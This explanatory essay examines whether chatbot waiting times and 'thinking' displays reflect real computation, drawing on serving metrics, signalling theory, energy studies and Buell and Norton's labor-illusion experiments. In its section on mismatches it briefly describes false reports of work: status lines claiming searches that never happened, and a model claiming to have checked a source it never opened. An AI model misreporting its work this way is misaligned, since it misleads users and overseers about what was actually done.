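# The labor illusion and AI chatbots: whether a thinking delay signals work that was not done

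## How a chatbot's waiting time relates to the computation behind its answer

Chatbots often pause before they answer, but they may not be doing any work during the pause. Many fill it with a timer, a status message, or text suggesting that the program is reasoning. Users can easily take the pause as a sign of effort, and people tend to value a service more when they see work going into it, even if the result is identical (researchers call this the labor illusion). Suppose a chatbot finishes an answer in 2 seconds but displays the word "Thinking" for 20 seconds before showing it. No machine is doing anything for the user in the last 18 seconds, and the answer doesn't change, so a user who took the wait as a measure of care would be mistaken.

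How often that inference is wrong and when the gap amounts to deception both depend on what normally happens during a wait.

### From prompt to answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A user's prompt travels over the network to the provider's servers, which check the account and queue the request if they are busy. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft set of definitions for engineers, notes that under heavy load, queueing can take up most of the time before the first word appears.

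Next the model reads the prompt, a step called prefill. The chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one, so that later steps don't have to repeat the work. Long prompts take longer, though sources differ on how much longer. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation as growing with the square of the prompt's length, so that 32,000 tokens need four times the work of 16,000. Gaikwad describes the time as growing roughly in proportion to length. These accounts are closer than they seem, because only the computation for attention, which compares each token with the ones before it, grows with the square, and it makes up most of the work only when prompts are very long.

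The model then writes one token at a time, adding each to the text so far. Every token takes a full pass through the model, which can't start until the previous token exists. Writing a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand steps, although the model can read that many more or less at once.

Most of this writing can happen before the answer begins if the chatbot uses a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The tokens in the trace are called reasoning tokens. Together AI, a company that runs other developers' models, returns the trace in a separate field, according to its *Reasoning* page. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hides the trace from programmers who build on its models but bills them for the tokens. OpenAI says its models usually generate between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning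 tokens, depending on the problem. The median reply in a 2024 log of conversations on Microsoft's cloud was 41 tokens, according to Agrawal and colleagues, so the hidden part can easily be a hundred times longer than the visible part.

Finally, the model writes the answer, also token by token. Nearly all chatbots stream the answer, showing each piece as it arrives. Time to first token is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of the answer. Engineers sometimes define it slightly differently. The *Metrics* page from the chip maker NVIDIA uses the time to the first token received, which may well be a reasoning token if the service streams its trace. For the user, the wait includes the time taken to generate the trace and, if the product does not stream, the whole answer.

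For a single trace, the wait is then a sum:

time to first token = network + queue + reading the prompt + (reasoning tokens ÷ tokens per second) + holding time

Only two parts of a chatbot's waiting time involve computing the answer: reading the prompt and generating reasoning tokens. Time in the queue lengthens the wait without adding work, as does deliberately holding back a finished answer. The wait also changes with the number of tokens generated per second, even when the amount of work stays the same.

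### Why the wait and the work come apart

Speed makes the largest difference, and providers openly sell it. On its *Fast mode* page, Anthropic offers Claude models at up to 2.5 times the normal output speed for a higher price. The faster configuration runs the same model with the same capabilities. Anthropic says it increases output tokens per second but doesn't shorten the time to first token. Reasoning tokens are output tokens, though, so a user waiting through a long reasoning trace should still see the answer start sooner.

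OpenAI sells its GPT-6 Astra model at four speeds. Flex is the cheapest and slowest. Next come Standard and a tier that runs up to 2.5 times faster, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode* guide. The top tier, Ultrafast, runs at up to 8 times the Standard speed, according to Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. The range was wider for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertised up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, 14 times the Standard rate, which implies a Standard rate of roughly 54 tokens a second. At those rates, the same reasoning trace would take a minute and a half on Standard and about six seconds on Ultrafast.

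Speed also varies within a tier because users share the hardware. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, continuous batching, in which the chip advances many users' requests by one token in each short step. NVIDIA points out that adding users to the batch raises the system's total output but lowers each user's speed. Longer texts in the batch also slow each step, according to *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026). The pace can change mid-answer as other requests start and finish. A user may therefore wait longer simply because other people are sending long documents.

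Congestion of this kind also occurs in ordinary use. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Answers of the same length from the same model took different times to arrive, depending on how busy the model's provider was and on how the site's server handled slow providers. Paying for speed only partly solves the problem. When a customer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may move some Fast mode requests down to Standard. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Code, its programming tool, once a user reaches a limit, and turns a small icon gray to show it. Programmers who call these models directly can check the speed they got in a field of the response, but people using a chat window mostly have only the waiting time to go by.

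A service can also use more computation without making the user wait longer. It can generate several independent answers to the same prompt in parallel, then return the most common one or the one that a second model scores highest. Generating eight answers this way takes about eight times the computation of generating one, but about the same amount of time. In a commercial product, the extra work may still add some delay. OpenAI's "pro" mode does more model work for each answer and bills for the total, and OpenAI recommends it for tasks that can tolerate a longer wait.

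In the reverse case, an operator can save one reply to a question many people ask and serve it again. As Chen and colleagues observe, such a reply takes almost no computation to produce, and the operator can show it at once or at any pace, including that of a model writing a new reply.

Displaying a model's thinking text can also delay its answer. Anthropic never shows the raw trace. According to its *Thinking* page, the thinking text that developers can request is a summary written by a different model. The same page explains that if developers leave out the summary, the answer starts sooner because the server has less to send first, but the model does the same reasoning and the bill is the same.

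### The same minute, with and without work

An example with round numbers shows how large these gaps can get. The queue is empty, the prompt is short, and the model writes 3,000 reasoning tokens at either 50 or 1,500 tokens a second. Both speeds are assumptions, but plausible ones. The lower is close to the Standard rate worked out above for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher is about half the speed of roughly 3,000 tokens a second that SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new open-model* (2025) reported for an open reasoning model.

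| Case | New reasoning tokens | Wait before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One trace at 50 tokens a second | 3,000 | 60 seconds |
| One trace at 1,500 tokens a second | 3,000 | 2 seconds |
| Eight parallel traces at 50 tokens a second each | 24,000 | about 60 seconds |
| Eight parallel traces at 1,500 tokens a second each | 24,000 | about 2 seconds |
| Stored answer, shown at once | none | well under a second |
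| Stored answer, held back for a minute | none | 60 seconds |

The factor of eight is approximate because parallel samples can share one reading of the prompt, the longest of the eight traces sets the wait, and a bigger batch slows every step a little. These effects don't change the conclusion much. A one-minute wait could involve no reasoning tokens, 3,000, or 24,000, and the user who waited two seconds may have received eight times as much computation as the user who waited a minute.

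Waiting time still provides some evidence, because a model that writes one token after another cannot produce a trace longer than its speed multiplied by the wait. At 50 tokens a second, a model can write at most 100 reasoning tokens in any one trace during a two-second wait. A very quick reply from a slow model therefore rules out long deliberation, but a wait of any length does not guarantee a minimum amount of work.

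If the model, its speed and the load stay the same, a longer pause usually means a longer reasoning trace. OpenAI describes its models as using fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. A user who is familiar with one product's usual pauses may therefore be right to conclude that an unusually long one means a harder question. But that conclusion can be wrong if the model, its speed or the load has changed, and the user has no way of knowing whether it has.

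### Three ways a display can mismatch the work

The first kind of mismatch is idle delay, waiting time in which no machine computes anything for the answer. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, deliberately added such a delay to a chat page that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Their server held back the model's text so that it began to appear 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the prompt, depending on the participant's assigned group. The same set-up could start an answer after 2 seconds, so the experimenters added at least 18 of the 20 seconds. The first few of those added seconds may not have been strictly idle, because the model may still have been writing the end of its answer. Time in a queue is also idle delay, but nobody adds it for effect, and that difference in motive matters a good deal for whether a delay is dishonest.

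To establish idle delay, an investigator needs to know when the model produced the text and when the interface showed it. The operator's logs or source code can supply both times. Timing the wait from the user's side is not enough, because a held answer, a queued request and a slow chip all look the same to the user.

Redundant reasoning is real computation that does not change the final answer. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It reaches 408 within the first 50 tokens, then spends another 2,950 recalculating by other methods before replying 408. At 50 tokens a second, the response takes a minute, though the model had the answer after one second. Even perfect server logs would show the chip busy throughout, and the provider would be entitled to bill for every token, so neither timing nor billing can reveal the redundancy. Detecting it requires shortening or altering the trace and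 seeing whether the answer changes. A check that was redundant for this answer could still be worth running, since it might catch a mistake on the next question.

A false report of work is a display or statement that describes a step that did not take place, such as a status line that reads "Searching 12 websites" while the program sends no search requests. A false report does not require a delay, since a model can reply within two seconds that it has checked a figure against a source it never opened. To test such a claim, an investigator has to compare it with a record of the steps themselves, such as search requests, files opened or code run. Outsiders often lack that record for steps that supposedly happened inside the reasoning, because OpenAI withholds the reasoning trace from developers and Anthropic provides at most a summary of it.

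One display can involve more than one of these mismatches. The chatbot that held a finished answer for 18 seconds added idle delay. Whether it also made a false report depends on how literally users take the word "Thinking", which on many products is little more than a label for waiting. If the screen had read "Checking your figures" for those 18 seconds, the report would clearly have been false.

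## Theory: why labor and computation signal different things

Customers can learn something useful from seeing how much effort a worker puts in. Someone who watches a tailor spend an hour on a hem learns a little about the tailor, even if they can't judge the stitching. Economists have a theory of when such inferences are sound. Much of that theory does not hold for chatbots, though one part does.

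### When visible effort carries information

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies employers who can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. They can see the applicant's schooling, which Spence called a signal, meaning a visible trait that people can change at some cost to themselves. Spence counted time and mental strain as costs, along with money. Schooling separates productive applicants from the rest only if it costs the productive ones less. If it costs everyone the same, everyone who faces the same wages will make the same choice, and employers will learn nothing from it.

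An hour of visible work can signal a worker's quality, as schooling can. Suppose clients hire translators whose work they can't judge. A careful translator's work is worth $80 to them and a careless one's is worth $50. Clients can see whether a translator spends an extra hour on the text, and they pay $80 if so and $50 if not. The hour costs a careful translator $20 in effort and lost time and a careless one $40, because checking is easier with practice.

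| Translator | Pay without the hour | Pay with the hour | Cost of the hour | Left after the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $50 | $80 | $20 | $60 |
| Careless | $50 | $80 | $40 | $40 |

The careful translator is $10 better off for spending the hour and the careless one $10 worse off. So only careful translators spend it, and the clients' guess turns out right every time. This works as long as the extra pay, $30 here, lies between the two costs:

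cost to the careful < extra pay < cost to the careless

Spence's own example works the same way. One group produces 1 unit and the other 2, and *y* units of schooling cost the first group *y* and the second *y*/2. Employers who pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of schooling, and 1 to everyone else, will sort the groups correctly if *y*\* is between 1 and 2.

Unequal rewards can also separate careful translators from careless ones. Suppose the hour costs every translator $40, but a careful translator uses it to remove mistakes, which brings back clients worth another $25. The careful translator then ends up with $65 and the careless one with $40. Either would have $50 after skipping the hour, so only the careful one gains by spending it.

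In the table, the hour doesn't improve the translation. The careful translator's work is worth $80 with or without it. Paying more for visible effort can therefore be reasonable even if the effort doesn't improve the work, provided the customer can't see the quality directly and the effort is harder for bad workers to supply.

### When anyone can produce the delay

Now suppose the translators work from home and deliver by email. They can leave a finished translation in the outbox for an hour, which inconveniences only the client. Careless translators will do this because it gets them $80 instead of $50. Clients then can't use the delay to tell who did the work, so if one translator in five is careful, they have no reason to pay more than $56, the value of the average translation.

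The delay may continue, though. If clients still suspect that quick translators are careless and pay them $50, every translator is $6 better off waiting. Clients could end up waiting an hour for every translation and learning nothing from the delay.

This can happen even if the delay costs money. If clients still paid $80 and the delay cost every translator $20, both careful and careless translators would pay for it, because it would leave them with $60 rather than $50.

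Something similar happened on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for freelance work. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that cover letters closely tailored to the job post predicted hiring, and interpreted the tailoring as a sign of ability. The site then gave some workers an AI tool that wrote cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool arrived. The drop was immediate, and larger among experienced employers. Employers turned instead to work histories, which no tool can generate in a few seconds. Tailoring kept some of its value, perhaps because only some workers had the tool.

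An operator that holds back a finished chatbot answer is acting like the translators who held finished work in their outboxes. This idle delay fails Spence's test outright. Real reasoning is a harder case because it costs the operator something.

### What a model's reasoning costs

Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, split the energy of a request into two parts:

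energy = fixed energy + (tokens written × energy per token)

The fixed part covers reading the prompt and setting up. In one test, a small model read prompts of 2,048 tokens and wrote 512 tokens for each, and everything after the first written token took 91% of the energy. With a long reasoning trace, that share is even higher.

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a typical query to a large model uses 0.31 watt-hours and a long reasoning query uses 3.91, about 13 times as much. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* reports that those figures are based on a median output of 300 tokens for the typical query and 5,000 for the long one. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the long query costs less than a tenth of a cent. But Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries a day would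 use 0.7 gigawatt-hours if all were typical, and 1.7 if a tenth were long.

Customers pay far more than the price of the electricity. Willison's blog post *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) reports the cost of asking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for the same drawing, a pelican riding a bicycle, at three effort settings: 11.55 cents at "high", 17.70 cents at "xhigh" and 88.71 cents at "max". At Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, 88.71 cents buys about 22,000 tokens, counting both the reasoning and the drawing. Reasoning usually makes up most of such a bill, with a median share of 94.7% across the reasoning runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026).

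Studies differ on whether every token takes the same amount of energy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) compared one model with thinking switched on and off. On competition math problems, thinking added 75% more tokens and about 75% more energy, so the energy per token hardly changed. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tested models on fully loaded servers. In the longest outputs, the last tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates that a small model uses 3.35 times the energy when its reasoning doubles from about 2,000 tokens to 4,000. Server load probably explains much of the disagreement. Long texts fill a chip's memory, so a busy chip can serve fewer users at once, and each token accounts for a larger share of the chip's power.

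Reasoning therefore has a real cost, but Spence's argument also requires that cost to be lower when the work is good, and it isn't. A chip uses about as much energy to write a thousand tokens of repetition as a thousand tokens that catch a mistake. Weaker models are also often cheaper to run at length. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, its everyday model, and Willison's pelican cost 13.69 cents on Sol at the "max" setting. If users took long reasoning as a sign of a good model, the seller of the cheaper model could supply it more easily, which is the opposite of what the theory requires.

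### Quality, care and gratitude

People draw at least three conclusions from effort: that the result is good, that the worker cares about them, and that they owe the worker something in return. These conclusions depend on different facts about the worker, so one could be justified for a model even if another is not.

Psychologists call the inference from effort to quality the effort heuristic. In a 2004 experiment by Kruger and colleagues, people compared two paintings by the same artist and gave the higher rating to whichever one they believed had taken 18 hours rather than 4. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020), participants saw slowness as a sign of effort in both human forecasters and forecasting algorithms, but they took effort as a sign of accuracy only in the humans. The researchers' explanation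 is that people think forecasting is easy for an algorithm, so a slow one seems to be struggling. People may not see a slow chatbot the same way, particularly on tasks they consider hard for a computer.

When comparing chatbots, there are good reasons to doubt that more effort indicates higher quality. A translator decides how long to check a text, so the time spent is evidence about the translator. But how much a model reasons depends partly on a setting that a developer chooses, so a long reasoning trace may only reflect a high setting. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide lists levels from "none" to "xhigh" and advises developers to treat the setting as "a tuning knob, not the primary way to recover quality".

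Comparisons between models also show that more computation does not always produce better results. In Yang and Armour's tests, Granite-4.2-30b with thinking on scored 77.6 across seven benchmarks and used 1,307 watt-hours, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B with thinking off scored 79.5 and used 49. Granite used about 27 times as much energy and scored slightly lower. Progress can also reduce visible effort. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that both models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

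A worker shows care by giving something up. An hour spent on one client can't be spent on another or at home, so a person who stays late shows how much the client matters to them. A model has no free time to give up. The company decides how much computation a user gets, usually for a whole class of customers at once, and the interface may set the pace at which they see the result. A company that provides long reasoning on a flat monthly subscription spends its own money on its subscribers' answers, which is a kind of care, though not a personal one. If the company bills by the token, long reasoning doesn't show even that kind of care, because a longer trace brings in more revenue.

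Gratitude carries over least well from labor to computation. *The Labor Illusion*, the study that named the effect, found that perceived effort makes customers feel they should give something back. People normally feel this toward someone who took on a burden for them. A chatbot's provider absorbs the cost of computation or passes it on in the price, and a customer who has paid for the computation owes nothing more. A model also doesn't tire as a person does. The closest thing to fatigue is that later tokens take more energy to generate because memory fills up, and the server clears that memory when the request ends. Whether a model could have interests of its own in how much it works is an open question, but even if it could, a timer controlled by the interface would be poor evidence of any burden on the model.

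### What a truthful measure of computation can show

More computation can produce better answers, just as more labor can produce better work. Vellaisamy and colleagues tested three small models on math problems from MATH-500 and school science questions from ARC-Challenge, capping the models' reasoning at 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. For two of the models, run on one type of chip, the results depended heavily on the problem.

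| Model and questions | Correct, 64-token cap | Correct, 1,024-token cap | Increase in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, math | 26.0% | 68.8% | 7.4 times |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 90.0% | 94.0% | 4.3 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, math | 5.6% | 13.4% | 3.7 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, science | 28.0% | 78.3% | 3.0 times |

Reasoning helped most when the questions were hard for the model but still solvable. Qwen already got nine in ten science questions right, so it had little room to improve. The DeepSeek model couldn't solve most of the math problems, even with another thousand tokens.

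These figures probably overstate what extra thinking does for an ordinary user. A cap of 64 tokens cuts a model off partway, and some of the gain at 1,024 comes from letting it finish. Yang and Armour tested something closer to the choice a chatbot user faces by comparing 44 pairs of set-ups with thinking on or off. Thinking multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised scores by a median of 4.5 points, though the score fell in 8 of the 44 pairs. Length limits affected this test too. In the four Qwen set-ups with the biggest losses, between 25% and 62% of answers hit the maximum length. When Yang and Armour reran four thinking models with a higher length limit, scores on a competition math test rose by 7 to 25 points, and the models used 1.1 to 6.1 times the energy.

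If a provider truthfully reports that a model wrote 10,000 reasoning tokens, the number is some evidence about the answer, but it is also evidence about the question. Models write more on harder questions, often the same ones that take people longer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models used more reasoning tokens on items that took people longer, even after controlling for the length of the item. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people and six models made content moderation choices. When both options involved the same slur, which made the choice harder, people took 31% longer and the models' reasoning grew by 51% to 306%.

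*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the effort setting made no difference to how closely the models' token counts tracked the mental effort people needed, though it tested only two models from one family. It also describes token count as a coarse measure of computation. Researchers still disagree in print about whether the match reveals anything about how models reason, but token count can be a useful guide to difficulty either way.

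More reasoning tends to improve a model's answer to a given question. But models also tend to reason longer on harder questions, which they get wrong more often. An unusually long trace may therefore come with an answer that is better than a quick attempt would have been but less reliable than the same model's answers to easy questions. These two effects are hard for a user to tell apart, because they usually ask a question once and see one trace.

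### People fake effort too

Signs of human effort are also unreliable. A garage can finish a car at ten in the morning and not call the owner until five, and consultants can bill for hours that nobody worked. If people are often wrong about each other's effort, it may seem unfair to hold chatbots to a higher standard.

The garage example is a fair objection, but it doesn't make a chatbot's delay evidence of work. The car in the parking lot is like the translation in the outbox. If customers can't see what happens during a wait, it is no better evidence of work by a mechanic than by a model. Effort that customers can watch is different because faking it also takes the faker's time. A shop assistant who pretends to search the stockroom for ten minutes loses those ten minutes and can't pretend for two customers at once. An operator can add 18 seconds to a million answers by changing one number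 in a program, and only the users lose any time.

Operators lose some impatient users when they add a delay. In principle, this loss could make the delay a signal of quality again, but only if users already knew which answers were good. They would have to stay with a slow chatbot when its answers were good and leave when they were bad, so that only a good chatbot could keep its users despite being slow. Users who could already tell good answers from bad would learn nothing new from the delay.

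Reputation is a more promising route to honesty. Spence built the theory around job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to become known for telling the truth and so have to rely on costly signals instead. AI companies sell to the same customers every day and could earn a reputation for accurately reporting how much their models computed. That gives them a reason to be accurate only if somebody can catch a false report. OpenAI gives developers an exact count of reasoning tokens with each response, but developers can't check the count because the reasoning trace is hidden.

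## Experiments on websites and human services: the labor illusion

In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Ryan Buell and Michael Norton of Harvard Business School tested whether people value a website more when it shows its work while they wait. They ran five experiments, four on a mock travel site and one on a mock dating site. The sites returned results the researchers had prepared instead of searching for them, so the wait couldn't affect the quality of the results.

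### The display against a progress bar and an instant result

In the first experiment, 266 people, each paid with a $5 gift certificate, searched online for the same flights. Some got their results at once. The rest waited 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 seconds while they saw either a progress bar alone or the same bar with a changing list of the sites "being searched" and an animation of fares coming in. Everyone got the same itineraries and prices. They then answered four questions on a seven-point scale about the service's quality, whether they would want to use it, what they would pay for it and whether other people would approve. Buell and Norton averaged the answers into a perceived-value score.

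The average score was 5.36 with the display and 4.96 without it. The difference is a little under half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. The average was higher with the display at every length of wait.

Scores tended to fall as the wait grew, with or without the display. Buell and Norton stretched the animation to fit each wait, so someone who waited a minute saw the same number of sites and fares as someone who waited ten seconds, at a sixth of the speed. If people took time itself as a sign of effort, they should have rated the one-minute search highest. A blog post about the study is titled *Do we prefer websites that take longer to load?* (2011), and this evidence suggests that people do not prefer them.

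In the second experiment, 118 people in a laboratory ran the same search on two travel sites that listed identical flights, then chose between the sites. One site gave results instantly and the other took 30 or 60 seconds. When the slow site showed its search, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute. In the paper's statistical model, showing the search multiplied the odds of choosing the slow site by about 3.7.

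Each of those percentages comes from about 30 people. The difference between the display and the bar is large enough to trust, but a 62% result could easily occur by chance if preferences were evenly split. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a display makes waiting acceptable than that most people would rather wait.

### How much work the display showed

People who see a running list of airlines may also learn that a travel site checks dozens of sources, and could reasonably value it more for that reason. The third experiment, with 143 people online, separated this information from the display. Some people first saw a list of the 100 sites that the travel site was preparing to search. They then got their results either at once or after watching a plain progress bar for 30 seconds. Buell and Norton also asked people how much effort they thought had gone into the search, how grateful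 and positive they felt toward the company, and how many sites they thought it had searched.

| What people saw | Wait | Value | Perceived effort | Gratitude | Sites searched (guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | none | 4.76 | 5.07 | 4.90 | 19 |
| List, then results | none | 4.97 | 5.13 | 5.09 | 25 |
| Progress bar | 30 seconds | 3.82 | 4.59 | 3.44 | 21 |
| List, then progress bar | 30 seconds | 4.49 | 4.75 | 4.43 | 53 |
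| Progress bar with running display | 30 seconds | 5.13 | 5.50 | 5.19 | 28 |

People who read the list and then waited guessed that the site had searched 53 sources, nearly twice as many as people guessed after watching the display, but they rated the service 0.64 points lower. The display evidently didn't raise the score by making people believe that the site had done more work. Relief from uncertainty doesn't explain the higher score either, since people felt about equally uncertain with the bar and with the display.

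Much of the display's advantage over the plain progress bar came from the bar's low score. The site scored almost a full point lower with 30 seconds of the bar than with instant results. With the display, it scored 0.37 points higher than with instant results, but Buell and Norton report no test of that difference, and in groups this small it could be chance. The bar's score is also uncertain, because the degrees of freedom in the paper's tests imply that only 18 people saw the bar alone, compared with 39 who saw the display.

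Buell and Norton proposed a chain of causes. The display makes the site seem to try harder, people feel grateful for the effort, and their gratitude makes the service seem more valuable. They call the gratitude step reciprocity, the feeling of owing something in return. To test the chain they used path analysis, which estimates how strongly each step predicts the next. The numbers are in standard deviations, so 0.58 means that a rise of one standard deviation in perceived effort goes with a rise of 0.58 in gratitude:

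display → (0.23) → perceived effort → (0.58) → gratitude → (0.68) → value

Multiplying the three gives about 0.09, so the chain as a whole is fairly weak, mainly because the display changed perceived effort only modestly. The other two links may look stronger than they are, because people answered all the questions in one sitting, after seeing the results, and the researchers never varied effort or gratitude separately. Someone who simply liked the site would probably call it thorough, feel positive toward the company and rate the service highly, whichever feeling came first. Random assignment establishes that the display raised the ratings, but the order of the feelings in between is a plausible guess.

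The fourth experiment varied the amount of work directly. All 116 people waited 30 seconds while the site supposedly searched either 3 sources or 36. It then returned 15 results or 433, with the same best flight in both cases. The number of sources made no significant difference to perceived value, but the display raised it from 4.46 to 4.89. The display also raised satisfaction and people's expected future use of the site. People seem to have registered the number of sources only loosely. On average, they guessed about 7 when the stated number was 3, and about 13 when it was 36.

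The amount of work may still matter. The display added 0.21 points with 3 sources, which was not significant, and 0.69 points with 36, which was. The difference between these two effects was not significant, but with about 29 people in each group, the test could have missed a moderate one. Buell and Norton call the number of sources "actual labor", which is misleading because both searches were imaginary and the experiment varied only how much work the site claimed to do.

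### When the search produced a poor match

In the fifth experiment, 280 people tried a mock dating site, Perfect Match, in a laboratory. Each person picked the traits they wanted in a partner and received one fictional match with a compatibility score of 96.4%. The researchers varied the match's photo, after a separate group of 45 people had rated pictures for them. In the version with a display, a counter ran through 127 possible matches while the person's chosen traits appeared on the screen.

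| Photo | Instant | Bar, 15 seconds | Display, 15 seconds | Bar, 30 seconds | Display, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 3.34 | 3.05 | 4.06 | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| Unattractive | 3.24 | 3.23 | 2.47 | 2.58 | 2.10 |

The photo hardly affected how people valued the service when the match came instantly, but it made a difference of about 1.6 points after 15 seconds of visible searching. Buell and Norton compare the site to an attentive waiter who brings terrible food and gets a small tip. A site looks incompetent if it finds nobody suitable after a visible effort, whereas an instant bad match may just be bad luck. People may have trusted the slow forecasting algorithms in Efendić and colleagues' study less for a similar reason.

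The harm from a poor result was clearer than the benefit from a good one. With an unattractive photo, the display scored significantly below an instant result at both 15 and 30 seconds. With an attractive photo, its gain over an instant result fell just short of significance at 15 seconds and was close to zero at 30. Average photos produced no significant differences. The groups that waited had about 14 people each, so these figures are rough.

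Longer waits lowered the scores here as well, from 3.21 at 15 seconds to 2.84 at 30. According to Buell and Norton, the display's benefit starts to decline at about 30 seconds for flight searches and 15 for dating searches. They suggest that people expect a flight search to take longer, because a travel site has to query other companies' databases while a dating site searches its own.

Together, the rating experiments give little evidence that a wait with a display is better than no wait. Most of the evidence for that comes from the choice experiment. There is much stronger evidence that a display is better than a plain progress bar when the result is decent.

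### Effort by artists and firms

People also judge work by its effort when they don't have to wait for it. In *The effort heuristic* (2004), Justin Kruger and colleagues told people that a poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on a poem. Those told 18 hours liked the poem more and thought it was worth more money. In the second experiment, the comparison of two paintings mentioned earlier, the researchers swapped the supposed hours for half of the participants, and people still tended to favor whichever painting they thought had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on effort about as much as novices did.

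In the third experiment, participants were told that a blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on a piece of medieval armor. Those told 110 hours rated the armor higher, and the difference was larger when the picture was blurry. People apparently rely on effort most when they can't see the quality for themselves.

In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the first two experiments with people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They replicated the painting result but not the poem result. A revised version of the poem study, on the recruitment site Prolific, gave mixed results. The painting study asked people to compare two works directly, which may make a difference in hours easier to take into account than when judging a single poem.

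What people infer from effort also depends on what they believe about the work. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) led some people to think that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. People's readiness to treat effort as a sign of quality then depended on which idea they had in mind. With amateur work, effort may even count against the maker. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe an "effort-derogation effect" in students' ratings of twenty everyday drawings.

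These findings are compatible with the travel site's, where more time lowered the ratings. Kruger's participants only read about the hours an artist had spent, while the travel site's customers had to wait themselves. An extra 30 seconds in front of a screen inconveniences the customer, and any credit the site gets for effort has to make up for that.

Morales (2005), in *Giving Firms an "E" for Effort*, studied companies that put extra effort into making or displaying their products. In three laboratory experiments, people were willing to pay such firms more, preferred their stores and rated them more highly, even when the products were no better. Gratitude explained these responses, and Buell and Norton later proposed it as a link in their own causal chain. *Operational Transparency as a Service Design*, a study of hospitality, likewise found that seeing staff at work affected customers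 through gratitude and then perceived value.

Morales also found that when people concluded a firm was making the effort in order to persuade them, they no longer felt grateful and did not favor the firm. A display of work may therefore fail if customers see it as a sales technique. Buell and Norton didn't test this on their sites, but they warn companies that suspicion could undo the effect.

### Kitchens where the cooks can see the diners

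Human services are harder to interpret than websites because people may work differently when they know others can see them. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* (Buell, Kim and Tsay, 2017) studied a university dining hall where a solid wall separated the cooks at the grill from the diners. The researchers linked an iPad in the kitchen to another at the ordering station by silent video, so they could let the diners see the cooks, the cooks see the diners, both or neither. When both could see each other, diners rated the food 22.2% higher and orders took 19.2% less time.

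News reports often give smaller figures. For example, The Daily Meal's *Food Tastes Better When The Cook Can See You, Says Harvard Study* gives 17.3% and 13.2%, which come from a 2014 draft. According to a 2015 revision, the larger numbers come from the researchers' "fully specified models".

The 2014 draft compares the four arrangements using surveys of 328 diners and the preparation times of 589 orders. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the food was 4.68 when neither side could see the other, 5.15 when only the cooks could see the diners, and 5.49 when both could see each other. When only the cooks could see, the diners didn't know they were visible, so the food itself had probably improved. An observer in the kitchen noticed that cooks overcooked food less often and handled orders more promptly when they and the diners could see each other. One cook explained that customers' appreciation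 "makes me want to improve."

When only the diners could see, their satisfaction was 4.87, not significantly different from the baseline, and their rating of the service as a whole didn't improve either. This arrangement is the closest to the travel site, because the customers can see the work but the workers can't see the customers. It may have failed because few people looked, since only 18.3% of the diners surveyed had noticed the iPads and most moved on to other parts of the hall after ordering. When the cooks could already see the diners, letting the diners see the cooks as well raised the rating of the service from 4.70 to 5.19.

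The 22.2% improvement therefore combines a change in the food with a change in how diners saw the service. On the travel site, only the customer's view of the service could change, because a program doesn't search more carefully when someone is watching. The dining hall figure is therefore weak evidence of what an animation could achieve.

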